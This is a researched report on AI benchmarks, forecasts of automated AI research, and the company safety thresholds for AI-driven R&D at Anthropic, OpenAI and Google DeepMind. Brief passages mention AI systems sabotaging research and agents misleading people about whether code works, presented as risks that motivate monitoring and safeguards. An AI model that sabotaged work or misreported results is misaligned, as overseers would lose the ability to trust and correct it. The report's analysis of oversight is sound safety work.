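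The chance of success on a real project is higher than the formula gives, because a worker that notices a mistake can fix it. An AI that caught and fixed half its errors would go from 95% to 97.5% on each step, and from 36% to 60% on the whole project. This is presumably why the second AI, the critic, helped. Also, not everything an AI does is a necessary step. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted between 24 and 60 turns per GDPval task for four leading models, and a model can use some of those turns to correct earlier ones.

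Evidence on whether AI does worse on longer tasks is mixed. On GDPval, AI won most often on tasks that take people less than two hours, and its win rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, AI was no less successful on projects that took people longer, according to the Center for AI Safety. Current AI can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but it can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Time horizons, which rate AI by the length of task it can complete, are therefore a poor fit for freelance work. The results also suggest that the gap between the two benchmarks is due more to the kind of work than to its length.

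### Whether such tests predict the automation of jobs

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that GDPval has failed as an early sign of automation, because AI matched human experts on it within months of its release but the economic effects remained small. The essay attributes this to benchmarks in general, which have to be quick to run and easy to repeat, so their creators choose clean tasks with a clear end, unlike many tasks in real jobs.

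An Epoch AI essay proposes that people in many professions pick three tasks they do regularly, try for a while to get AI to do each one, write down where it fails, and forecast when it will succeed. Its author tried this with work at Epoch AI, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each task.

| Task | Result in early 2026 | When success becomes as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | A working site with wrong figures and missing features | Late 2027 |
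| Write an article from survey results | After about forty comments, still easier to rewrite from scratch | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article onto two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The last of these is tedious work that takes a person about two hours. Success at all three still wouldn't mean AI could do the job, because the author would spend more time on whatever remained. For example, if AI wrote better podcast questions than Epoch AI's staff, the staff would still have to think of good follow-up questions during the conversation. Anyone who forecasts automation from a job's current tasks will therefore tend to expect it too early.

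Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models on real tasks at Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2, which had just completed 41% of the freelance projects.

This supports Epoch AI's view that benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is in an actual job. The argument from the economy is weaker. The essay appeared less than five months after GDPval, and an early sign is supposed to come before the change. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so small effects in early 2026 are little evidence either way. Epoch AI's method also has problems. The person judging the AI's work may have unusual preferences or an interest in seeing it fail, and it's hard to compare three tasks in one office with three in another.

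Brand and Burnham, who also write for Epoch AI, would still use the benchmarks, but they expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores rise, mainly as an assistant. Once AI could do most self-contained tasks, professionals would spend less time doing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as many programmers already do. Fixed tasks with a human reference also make it possible to compare models from different years, which is difficult with personal trials.

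Broad coverage may be another advantage. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once instead of suddenly mastering a few. If so, an average over many occupations is a reasonable guide to AI's general progress. The recent jump in freelance scores could still fit this pattern, because steady improvement on each step can produce a sudden rise in completed projects, as the 20-step example shows.

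Kan and colleagues think a general benchmark should not be based on GDP shares or lists of occupations, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields. That is a good reason for investors to watch those fields. But GDPx leaves out insurance, real estate and government, so people who work in those sectors would learn little from it about their own jobs.

### A profession without its people or its AI

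Neither benchmark measures what a profession would produce if it lost its members or its AI tools. In the Remote Labor Index, the freelancers completed every project, by definition, and Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, which suggests that losing the people would reduce output far more than losing the AI. Fable 5.2's result also depended on people, who wrote the briefs, collected the files and decided which results were good enough. Without them, an AI would first have to find out what each client wanted, and would probably complete fewer projects.

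The automation rate also leaves out cost, but a removal test should compare output for the same budget. In July, the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If Fable 5.2 had the same limit, each success could cost up to about $363, including the money spent on failures. That is more than the median project's price of $200 but well below the average of $633. Whether Fable 5.2 or human freelancers would produce more for a fixed budget could therefore depend on the mix of projects.

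A removal test would need to cover a whole practice. One architecture office could keep its architects but go back to the software of 2020, while a similar office had no architects and used current AI to handle every enquiry. After a year, someone would compare the work that clients had accepted and paid for. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index cover only the middle of a project, starting after somebody has written the brief and stopping before the client can ask for changes.

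## The AI Futures Project's milestones, from automated coder to automated researcher

AI research, like freelance work, involves deciding what to build and then building it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses this distinction in its milestones for automating AI research. The first milestone covers coding, the next adds choosing experiments and learning from them, and the last ones describe AI far more capable than any person. The group became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and AI capabilities then increase extremely fast.

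### From superhuman coder to automated coder

The coding milestone in *AI 2027* was the "superhuman coder". To qualify, an AI had to run efficiently enough that a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it had human research engineers. Each agent also had to complete coding tasks 30 times as fast, on average, as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would need to be able to run 6,000 such agents, each finishing in a day what would take its best engineer a month. The tasks included programming an experiment but not deciding which experiment to run.

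A company could do without its engineers long before it had anything like this. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) made the automated coder its main coding milestone instead. This is the removal test described earlier, in which the leading company would sooner fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. More exactly, an AI with 5% of a present-day company's computing power and no human coders must code as fast as the company's human coders would without AI. Using the estimates of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, the model put the automated coder in late 2030 and the old superhuman coder in December 2031, so dropping both factors of 30 moved the milestone only about a year earlier.

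### What remains after coding

Programming an experiment is only one step in learning from it. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a year. If AI cuts programming time from months to a day, the company can start sooner but still can't run more than 100 a year. Once the chips are always busy, better coding adds little, and progress depends mostly on which experiments the company runs.

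This is why the AI Futures Project treats research taste as a separate skill. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is about four times as valuable as one chosen by a median researcher (AI Futures Project). If that is right, a company whose AI improved from median to top research taste could get about four times as much value from experiments run on the same chips.

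It isn't clear how far AI's research taste lags behind its coding. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, cited preliminary results from a new organisation, P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste. But P-Zero had not published the evaluation, which used tasks with checkable answers, where AI tends to do best. Halstead also suggested that coding itself might stall on what he called "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether AI reasons soundly and does what people want. A company can't leave its code to agents that mislead it about whether the code works.

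### Milestones beyond coding

A superhuman AI researcher must be an automated coder with as much research taste as a staff in which everyone is as good as the company's best researcher. It may use another 1% of the company's computing power for this. The 2025 definition also required it to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as those researchers. Even without that condition, the milestone is harder to reach than Cotra's parity, which compares AI with the company's actual staff.

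The "superintelligent AI researcher" has to be better than the best researcher by twice the distance between the best and the median. The AI Futures Project measures these distances in standard deviations, s, of the company's researchers:

s(AI) − s(best) = 2 × (s(best) − s(median))

If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, or about one in 740, the AI must be 9 above it. Fewer than one person in a billion billion would be that good, so applying the definition means imagining researchers drawn from an endless supply of parallel Earths. The definition is precise in theory, but nobody could check whether an AI meets it by comparing the AI with real people.

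The remaining milestones go beyond AI research. The project's top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, much like Greenblatt's TEDAI. It could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States if given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must be able to do any 10% of them on half of the country's AI computing power, but needn't do them all at once. Artificial superintelligence exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Median professional" means the median person if everyone who sat the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for the job. This definition keeps the threshold from varying with the size of the profession.

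How quickly these milestones follow one another depends mainly on a contest between two effects. Better AI has better research taste, which speeds up research, but each further improvement also takes more research as the easy ideas run out. Let T be the time AI needs to double the speed-up it gives to research, and let each later doubling take b times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

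T × (1 − bⁿ)/(1 − b)

With T at six months and b at 0.7, ten doublings take about 19 months, and even an unlimited number would take no more than 20. With b at 1.2, ten doublings take 13 years. The 2025 scenario's model had b near 0.7. In the new model, with Lifland's estimates, the median b is 1.2 if only research taste improves, but 38% of simulations have b below 1. Growth in computing power makes progress faster than this calculation suggests. At the end of 2025, Lifland gave a 60% chance of superintelligence within three years of the automated coder, with more confidence in fast progress than the model supported.

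### Turning a time horizon into a date

The original version of the forecasting model starts from METR's time horizons. A forecaster extends the trend, picks a horizon long enough for an automated coder, and finds the date when the trend reaches it. The model then adjusts for changes in the growth of computing power and research staff, and for AI's contribution to its own development. It makes these adjustments using "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. An algorithm that halves the computing power needed for a given result doubles effective compute.

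Nobody knows which horizon is long enough. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at an 80% success rate would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. The table shows how a simple forecast changes with the horizon required, starting from a hypothetical AI with a one-hour horizon and counting 2,000 working hours to a year. In the last column, the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

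| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Wait if each takes 5.5 months | Wait if each takes 4 months | Wait if doublings get faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.4 | 3.4 years | 2.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 1 year | 11.0 | 5.0 years | 3.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 years | 12.6 | 5.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 100 years | 17.6 | 8.1 years | 5.9 years | 2.8 years |

In April 2026, Kokotajlo (2026) cut his requirement from 3 years to 1 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the table, that change brings the date forward by six to nine months. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the two changes together bring the date forward by about two years. His actual median moved by roughly a year and a half. Cutting the requirement from 100 years to one month would move the date much further, and there is little evidence to rule out either figure.

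The choice of horizon matters less if the doublings get faster. Kokotajlo thinks they eventually must. He takes an AI's horizon to be the length of task beyond which a company would do better to hire a person, so an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches an infinite horizon, whereas the trend in the last column reaches it after 40 months. But this argument doesn't establish when the acceleration starts, and a forecast depends on that date. With Kokotajlo's other estimates from December 2025 unchanged, switching from an accelerating trend to a steady one moved the forecast for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. A steady trend with the faster doubling seen in recent models gave 2030.

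### Using engineers' speed and company revenue instead

By August 2026, the forecasters were giving more weight to the method already described, in which Lifland and colleagues extrapolate software engineers' gain from AI. If u is the speed-up and the gain, u − 1, doubles every d months, the number of months until the automated coder is

d × log₂((u at automated coder − 1)/(u today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 today and 20 at the automated coder milestone, with a doubling time of 5 months. Reaching the milestone would take a bit more than four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

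The least certain input is how much AI helps engineers now. A METR study found a speed-up between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey, but Kokotajlo suspects they overestimated. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would lengthen the wait from 21 months to 33, while starting from 4 would shorten it to 13.

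Taken literally, the figure of 20 also implies that at the threshold, AI and people together would code 20 times as fast as either would alone, so removing the engineers at that moment would cut the speed of coding by 95%. On these numbers, an automated coder only reaches parity with people and is a long way from Cotra's 25% line, although the project describes it as able to "fully automate" coding. AI could still reach the two thresholds close together in time if it were improving quickly.

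Another method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from this method as from those based on engineers' speed and time horizons. The agreement offers some reassurance, but he supplied the guesses for all three methods, and the forecasters acknowledge that they could have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

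### How the forecasts moved

The pace of *AI 2027* never quite matched its authors' best guesses. It was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, as Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but by publication Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. The table gives their later medians.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
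|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | 2027 |

The forecasts moved later at the end of 2025 mostly because of corrections to the model, not disappointing AI, and moved earlier in 2026 mostly because of new evidence. They are still very uncertain. In August, the middle 80% of Lifland's forecast for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Since that month, the forecasts have been explicitly conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-ordered pause would not make them wrong.

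Kokotajlo also compares actual progress with the scenario. In August, progress seemed to be running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. A reader of the August update pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged as the dates approached, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning (Lifland and colleagues).

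The forecasters' views converged in November in response to METR's report that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier pace. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Since a superhuman AI researcher has to be an automated coder too, they must also have expected the automated coder by the end of 2027.

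They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste along a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending the speed-ups reported by staff gave mid-2028. They also took the simulations from their existing model and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In the median remaining simulation, the superhuman AI researcher arrived in February 2027.

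February 2027 deserves much less weight than the other dates. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Filtering therefore leaves a few unusual simulations from a model that the evidence had just contradicted. If the model missed the acceleration because of something it leaves out, those simulations could also be wrong about what comes next. The authors list possible reasons for the miss but reach no firm conclusion.

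METR's range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share of that is 80% in proportional terms, its contribution could be from about 1.2 to 2.4 times, and the lower figure would not have surprised many people much. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz thought the forecasters were moving in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

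Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing figures from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI can handle only much shorter pieces of real work than benchmarks suggest. The length of OpenAI's tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than in either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend. This is a serious problem for forecasts based on time horizons. It bears less directly on the November forecast's methods, several of which start from the pace of progress or from staff reports, though those have their own problems. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, the company on which that forecast relies most.

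### Newman's objection and the authors' reply

Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, used Amdahl's law to object to *AI 2027*. He argued that brilliant AI coders would accelerate research much less than their coding speed suggests, and that each new bottleneck would take time to remove.

The AI Futures Project answered that its scenario had allowed for this. In the forecast, superhuman coders outnumbered the engineers 30 to one and worked 30 times as fast, but they made AI research only about five times faster. Five is still high if we apply the formula strictly, because even if coding now took no time, it would have to have made up 80% of the original work. The estimate makes more sense if researchers change what they do. Lifland expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move to research that needs more labour and fewer chips, which the formula doesn't allow for.

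The December 2025 corrections nevertheless moved largely in the direction Newman had argued for. The new model predicted the superhuman coder five years later than the old one had. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before that point, partly because the old model had a bug and ignored that software improvements get harder to find. Another year came from treating computing power for experiments as a limit, which the old model had not done. The rest came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and other revised estimates.

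Second Thoughts later pointed out that, by the authors' own scoring, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted for that date. The overall score of 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark results and data-centre construction. One of the authors replied that the leading companies' revenue, which was 80% of the predicted figure at the time of scoring, had since exceeded it. Revenue is evidence that customers find AI useful, but AI can be useful to them without speeding up research.

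By November, the speed-up seemed to have gone from far behind the *AI 2027* scenario to ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a speed-up of 1.7 times was five months ahead. But the two comparisons used different evidence. The 17% came from the authors' estimate of how much AI was helping, while METR measured progress through scores on well-specified tests, which may improve faster than research as a whole. METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That finding would count heavily against Newman, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so outsiders can't yet check the evidence that matters most to this dispute.

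### Greenblatt's levels and the choice of baseline

Greenblatt had proposed a different scale in December 2024. Its levels depend on how much AI speeds up research labour, whatever skills it uses. At the threefold level, for example, AI is as useful to a company as having its employees work three times as fast. The scale doesn't require anyone to separate coding from research taste, and a company could in principle estimate its level while its staff are still working. But like any measure of speed-up, it can't show whether AI could do the research without humans.

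Speeding up research labour speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on chips. In August, the forecasters cited a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI was speeding up research labour 1.7 times. In November, they cited a figure of 1.7 from METR, but for progress rather than labour. If progress grows with the square root of labour, a 1.7-fold speedup in progress requires a 2.9-fold speedup in labour, so the November figure implies a larger effect from AI than the August one.

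Greenblatt's levels need a baseline, which is as hard to choose here as in his removal test, since companies use earlier AIs to train new ones. Suppose a company's staff would make 10 units of progress a year with no AI, 20 if they could use existing models only to write and grade training examples, and 60 with AI agents helping them as well. Progress with the agents is six times faster than with no AI, but only three times faster than with models used just for training examples. It is hard to say which baseline is right, because speeding up the staff is a poor substitute for a model that grades millions of answers. People couldn't grade that many by hand even if they worked three times as fast.

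The AI Futures Project's own model had a version of this problem until the forecasters corrected it in August. The model treated the current pace of progress as the pace people would achieve without AI. Once AI began to help noticeably, the model counted that help twice, first in the observed pace and again when it added the effects of automation, so its forecast date for the automated coder was too early. METR's comparison has a milder form of the same problem, because AI was already writing code and training data at the leading companies during the baseline period.

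## Company safety thresholds for automated AI research

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones to forecast them, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define similar ones to decide when their AI needs stronger safeguards. Each company publishes a safety framework that covers dangers such as biological weapons and also sets thresholds for automated AI research. Fast research is dangerous because new models could arrive faster than anyone can test them. AI systems that do much of the research would also have many chances to sabotage it, and anyone who stole such a model would in effect gain a research staff.

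### What the thresholds require

The table's Anthropic rows come from the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026. The OpenAI rows come from the 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the Google DeepMind rows use that company's 2025 wording.

| Level | Human comparator | Baseline | Speed-up required | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
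| Anthropic, by replacement | All its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Its own staff | None | Not specified |
| Anthropic, by pace | None | The expected pace and the fastest past pace, both without much AI help | 2 times | No minimum, and an expected doubling counts |
| OpenAI, High | A very good mid-career research engineer assisting each researcher | 2024 | None | Not specified |
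| OpenAI, Critical by ability | A research scientist, whom the AI must surpass | None | None | Not specified |
| OpenAI, Critical by pace | None | 2024 | 5 times | Several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | None | Historical rates | Substantial, with no figure | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Its own teams | None | Not specified |

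In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but Axios reported in August that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the framework's levels may have changed since. The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026) dates from April and still has levels for machine learning research.

AI can reach Anthropic's threshold by either path. Replacing the whole research staff is close to full automation, though the cost limit is generous enough that AI could qualify while people were still much cheaper. On the path based on pace, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or chips, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The fastest past pace must be measured over at least three generations of models, so one unusually good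 release can't set it.

OpenAI's High level is much easier to reach than its Critical level. High requires AI equivalent to an assistant for each researcher, which adds to the work a company can do, but people still run the research. Critical requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. OpenAI's example is an advance as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in about four weeks.

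How hard Google DeepMind's automation level is to reach depends on what "any team" means. If it means at least one team, AI would reach the level by replacing a single small team whose work was easy to automate. If it means every team, reaching the level is about as hard as replacing Anthropic's whole research staff.

None of the companies relies on a single test score to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give much detail about which evaluations will determine this, and asks for a reasoned argument instead. An internal group of leaders at OpenAI reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) uses early-warning tests, then makes a broader assessment of what the model can do and whether the risk is acceptable.

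The companies also differ in what they require once a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and its 2025 framework calls for halting development until the company has specified those safeguards. Google DeepMind requires stronger protection against model theft and a reviewed argument that deployment is safe. In 2025, it extended that review to large-scale use inside the company.

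Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for signs of misconduct by staff or AI systems. It commits to delaying development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if every competitor that will has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. It may pause at other times, but the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic's threshold is lower than OpenAI's Critical level, at 2 times instead of 5, but reaching it requires much less of the company.

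### More research labour and faster progress

OpenAI's High level is about research labour, while the levels based on pace are about research progress. Progress speeds up less than labour does, as with Greenblatt's levels.

As an illustration, suppose that the pace of progress varies as labour to the power 0.4 when computing power is fixed. To multiply progress by S, a company must multiply labour by

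S^(1/0.4) = S^2.5

Doubling progress then takes about 5.7 times the labour, and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up takes about 56 times. Doubling the labour makes progress only about 32% faster, so if OpenAI's assistants were each worth about as much as one researcher, the company could reach the High threshold with a speed-up that outsiders might not notice.

Anthropic's own example implies that even more labour would be needed. In the example's normal year, computing power triples and better methods triple what each unit of computing can achieve, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply a gain of 27 times, which is three years of normal improvement in one year. If the pace of improvement in methods varies as labour to the power 0.4, tripling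 that pace takes about 16 times the labour.

Anthropic's experience shows the gap between labour and progress. In informal polls, staff using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They had reported half that a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's progress had only roughly doubled over the past year.

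With an exponent of 0.4, 12 times the labour would make progress 2.7 times faster, and 6 times would make it about 2 times faster. The second result seems to fit well, because the benchmark scores partly reflect research done months earlier with weaker tools. But the exponent is only an illustration, and METR called the polls very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into answering them (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). One person's gain also doesn't fully carry over to the company, because chips still limit how many experiments it can run.

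### What the companies have found

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't believe AI had doubled the pace (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). In September it had still found no sustained doubling due to AI. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Mowshowitz reports that the card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7, and that METR raised this to about 1.9 by including models that Anthropic had not released.

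METR's 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the measurement can't show whether Anthropic is above or below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's August report, METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the August report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

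In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company had crossed the threshold by November. She works at METR but had no part in the project and didn't see the unredacted evidence.

Anthropic came to the same conclusion four days later. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's IPO prospectus. On 2 November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it told them it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

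The day before, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that Anthropic was uncertain but didn't think the model had met the threshold. It also said that the model didn't seem close to replacing the whole research staff. These statements are compatible, because successive models can improve at double the old pace even if none of them can do the research alone.

But the difference could affect Anthropic's duties. Its policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, and a model that crosses the research threshold counts as highly capable. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold through its overall pace, it isn't clear which of its models count. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

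OpenAI judged in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex was below High for self-improvement, but that judgment predates GPT-6 Astra and is a poor guide to OpenAI's current position. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of the company's levels (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025), and it reached the same conclusion about its newer model, Gemini 4 Argon. Because Google DeepMind's acceleration level has no numerical threshold, a company in Anthropic's position could conclude either that it had reached the level or that it had not.

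### Changes to the wording

Critics of these frameworks object that companies rewrite a threshold when their models get close to it. Anthropic's record partly supports them. Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI development. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only with the required safeguards in place.

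On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy. The new version dropped the entry-level threshold and set a new one at replacing the company's whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress.

Anthropic has since revised the new threshold twice. The February wording, which referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified progress, which is much harder to double. If it had chosen productivity, the company would have crossed the threshold even with the staff poll results heavily discounted.

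In July, Anthropic ruled out another way to reach the threshold. Suppose a company makes 10 units of progress a year. Easy ideas then run out, so it would make only 5 without AI, but AI brings it back up to 10. AI has doubled the pace from what it would otherwise be, but overall progress hasn't accelerated, so the company hasn't met the threshold under the July wording. Anthropic argues that the threshold is supposed to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. If other factors keep cancelling AI's contribution, progress may continue at its old pace.

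That definition of acceleration is reasonable, but it is a poor test for when to guard against sabotage. In the example, AI is responsible for half of the company's progress. A company that relies on AI this much has good reason to record what its AI systems do, even if its research is no faster than before. Anthropic's policy partly covers this gap with a separate threshold for AI systems that could carry out serious sabotage.

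Anthropic announced four months after the last revision that it had crossed the revised threshold, so the changes weren't simply a way to avoid crossing it. Anthropic also had reasons for the February rewrite that were unrelated to measurement, arguing that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. GovAI partly defends the rewrite in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. But the argument about competitors supports weaker obligations at the threshold, and doesn't explain why the entry-level threshold had to be removed. Anthropic could have kept it as an early warning with lighter duties, and acknowledges in the policy that earlier thresholds that are easier to measure may be sensible.

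Google DeepMind has also revised its levels, and explained in 2025 that it wanted to single out the threats that need the strictest measures. In 2026 it added another kind, called tracked capability levels, in certain domains.

### Whether companies can judge themselves

A company that decides it has reached a threshold may have to spend more on security or delay a product, which gives it a reason to avoid that conclusion. Outside reviewers don't have that incentive, but they need access. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. The essay also argues that OpenAI never defines a "superhuman" AI research scientist, even though AI is already superhuman at some narrow parts of research. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*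 similarly criticizes Google DeepMind's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outsiders check its work. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. For the November assessment, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

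Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). This is a fair reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't rule out showing them to more than one reviewer. If a second organisation examined the same data without seeing METR's conclusions, the public could learn how much those conclusions depended on METR's own judgement without the details being revealed to competitors.

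Anthropic had an incentive to say it had reached the threshold, as well as the usual incentive to deny it. Rapid self-improvement may attract investors, and a company about to go public can get into legal trouble more easily for leaving out a risk than for overstating one. The determination of 10 November was therefore less clearly against Anthropic's interest than it would have been in an ordinary safety report. Still, it agrees with Cotra's reading and is within METR's range, so there is little reason to think that Anthropic invented the acceleration.

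### Seeing acceleration in time

Another problem with a threshold based on pace is that the evidence arrives late. A model's test scores reflect research from the months before its training, and the public sees them only after release. Anthropic admitted in its November filings that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened, and that this might happen again.

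OpenAI's requirement that a speed-up last for several months lengthens the delay. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would produce 15 months' worth of progress before OpenAI could confirm that it had reached Critical. The requirement also prevents a single unusually fast month from triggering a halt. OpenAI's alternative route to Critical, a superhuman research scientist, is meant to give earlier warning, but it can only do that if someone can recognise when a system has reached that level.

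Anthropic avoids some of the delay by counting a doubling it expects. This is probably the right choice for a safety threshold, because safeguards take time to build, but it leaves outsiders with even less to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic hasn't said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Its forecasts for those models were among the material it kept METR from discussing.

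Deciding early also helps only if the company uses the extra time. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future models. In the same post, he recommended 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait. Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

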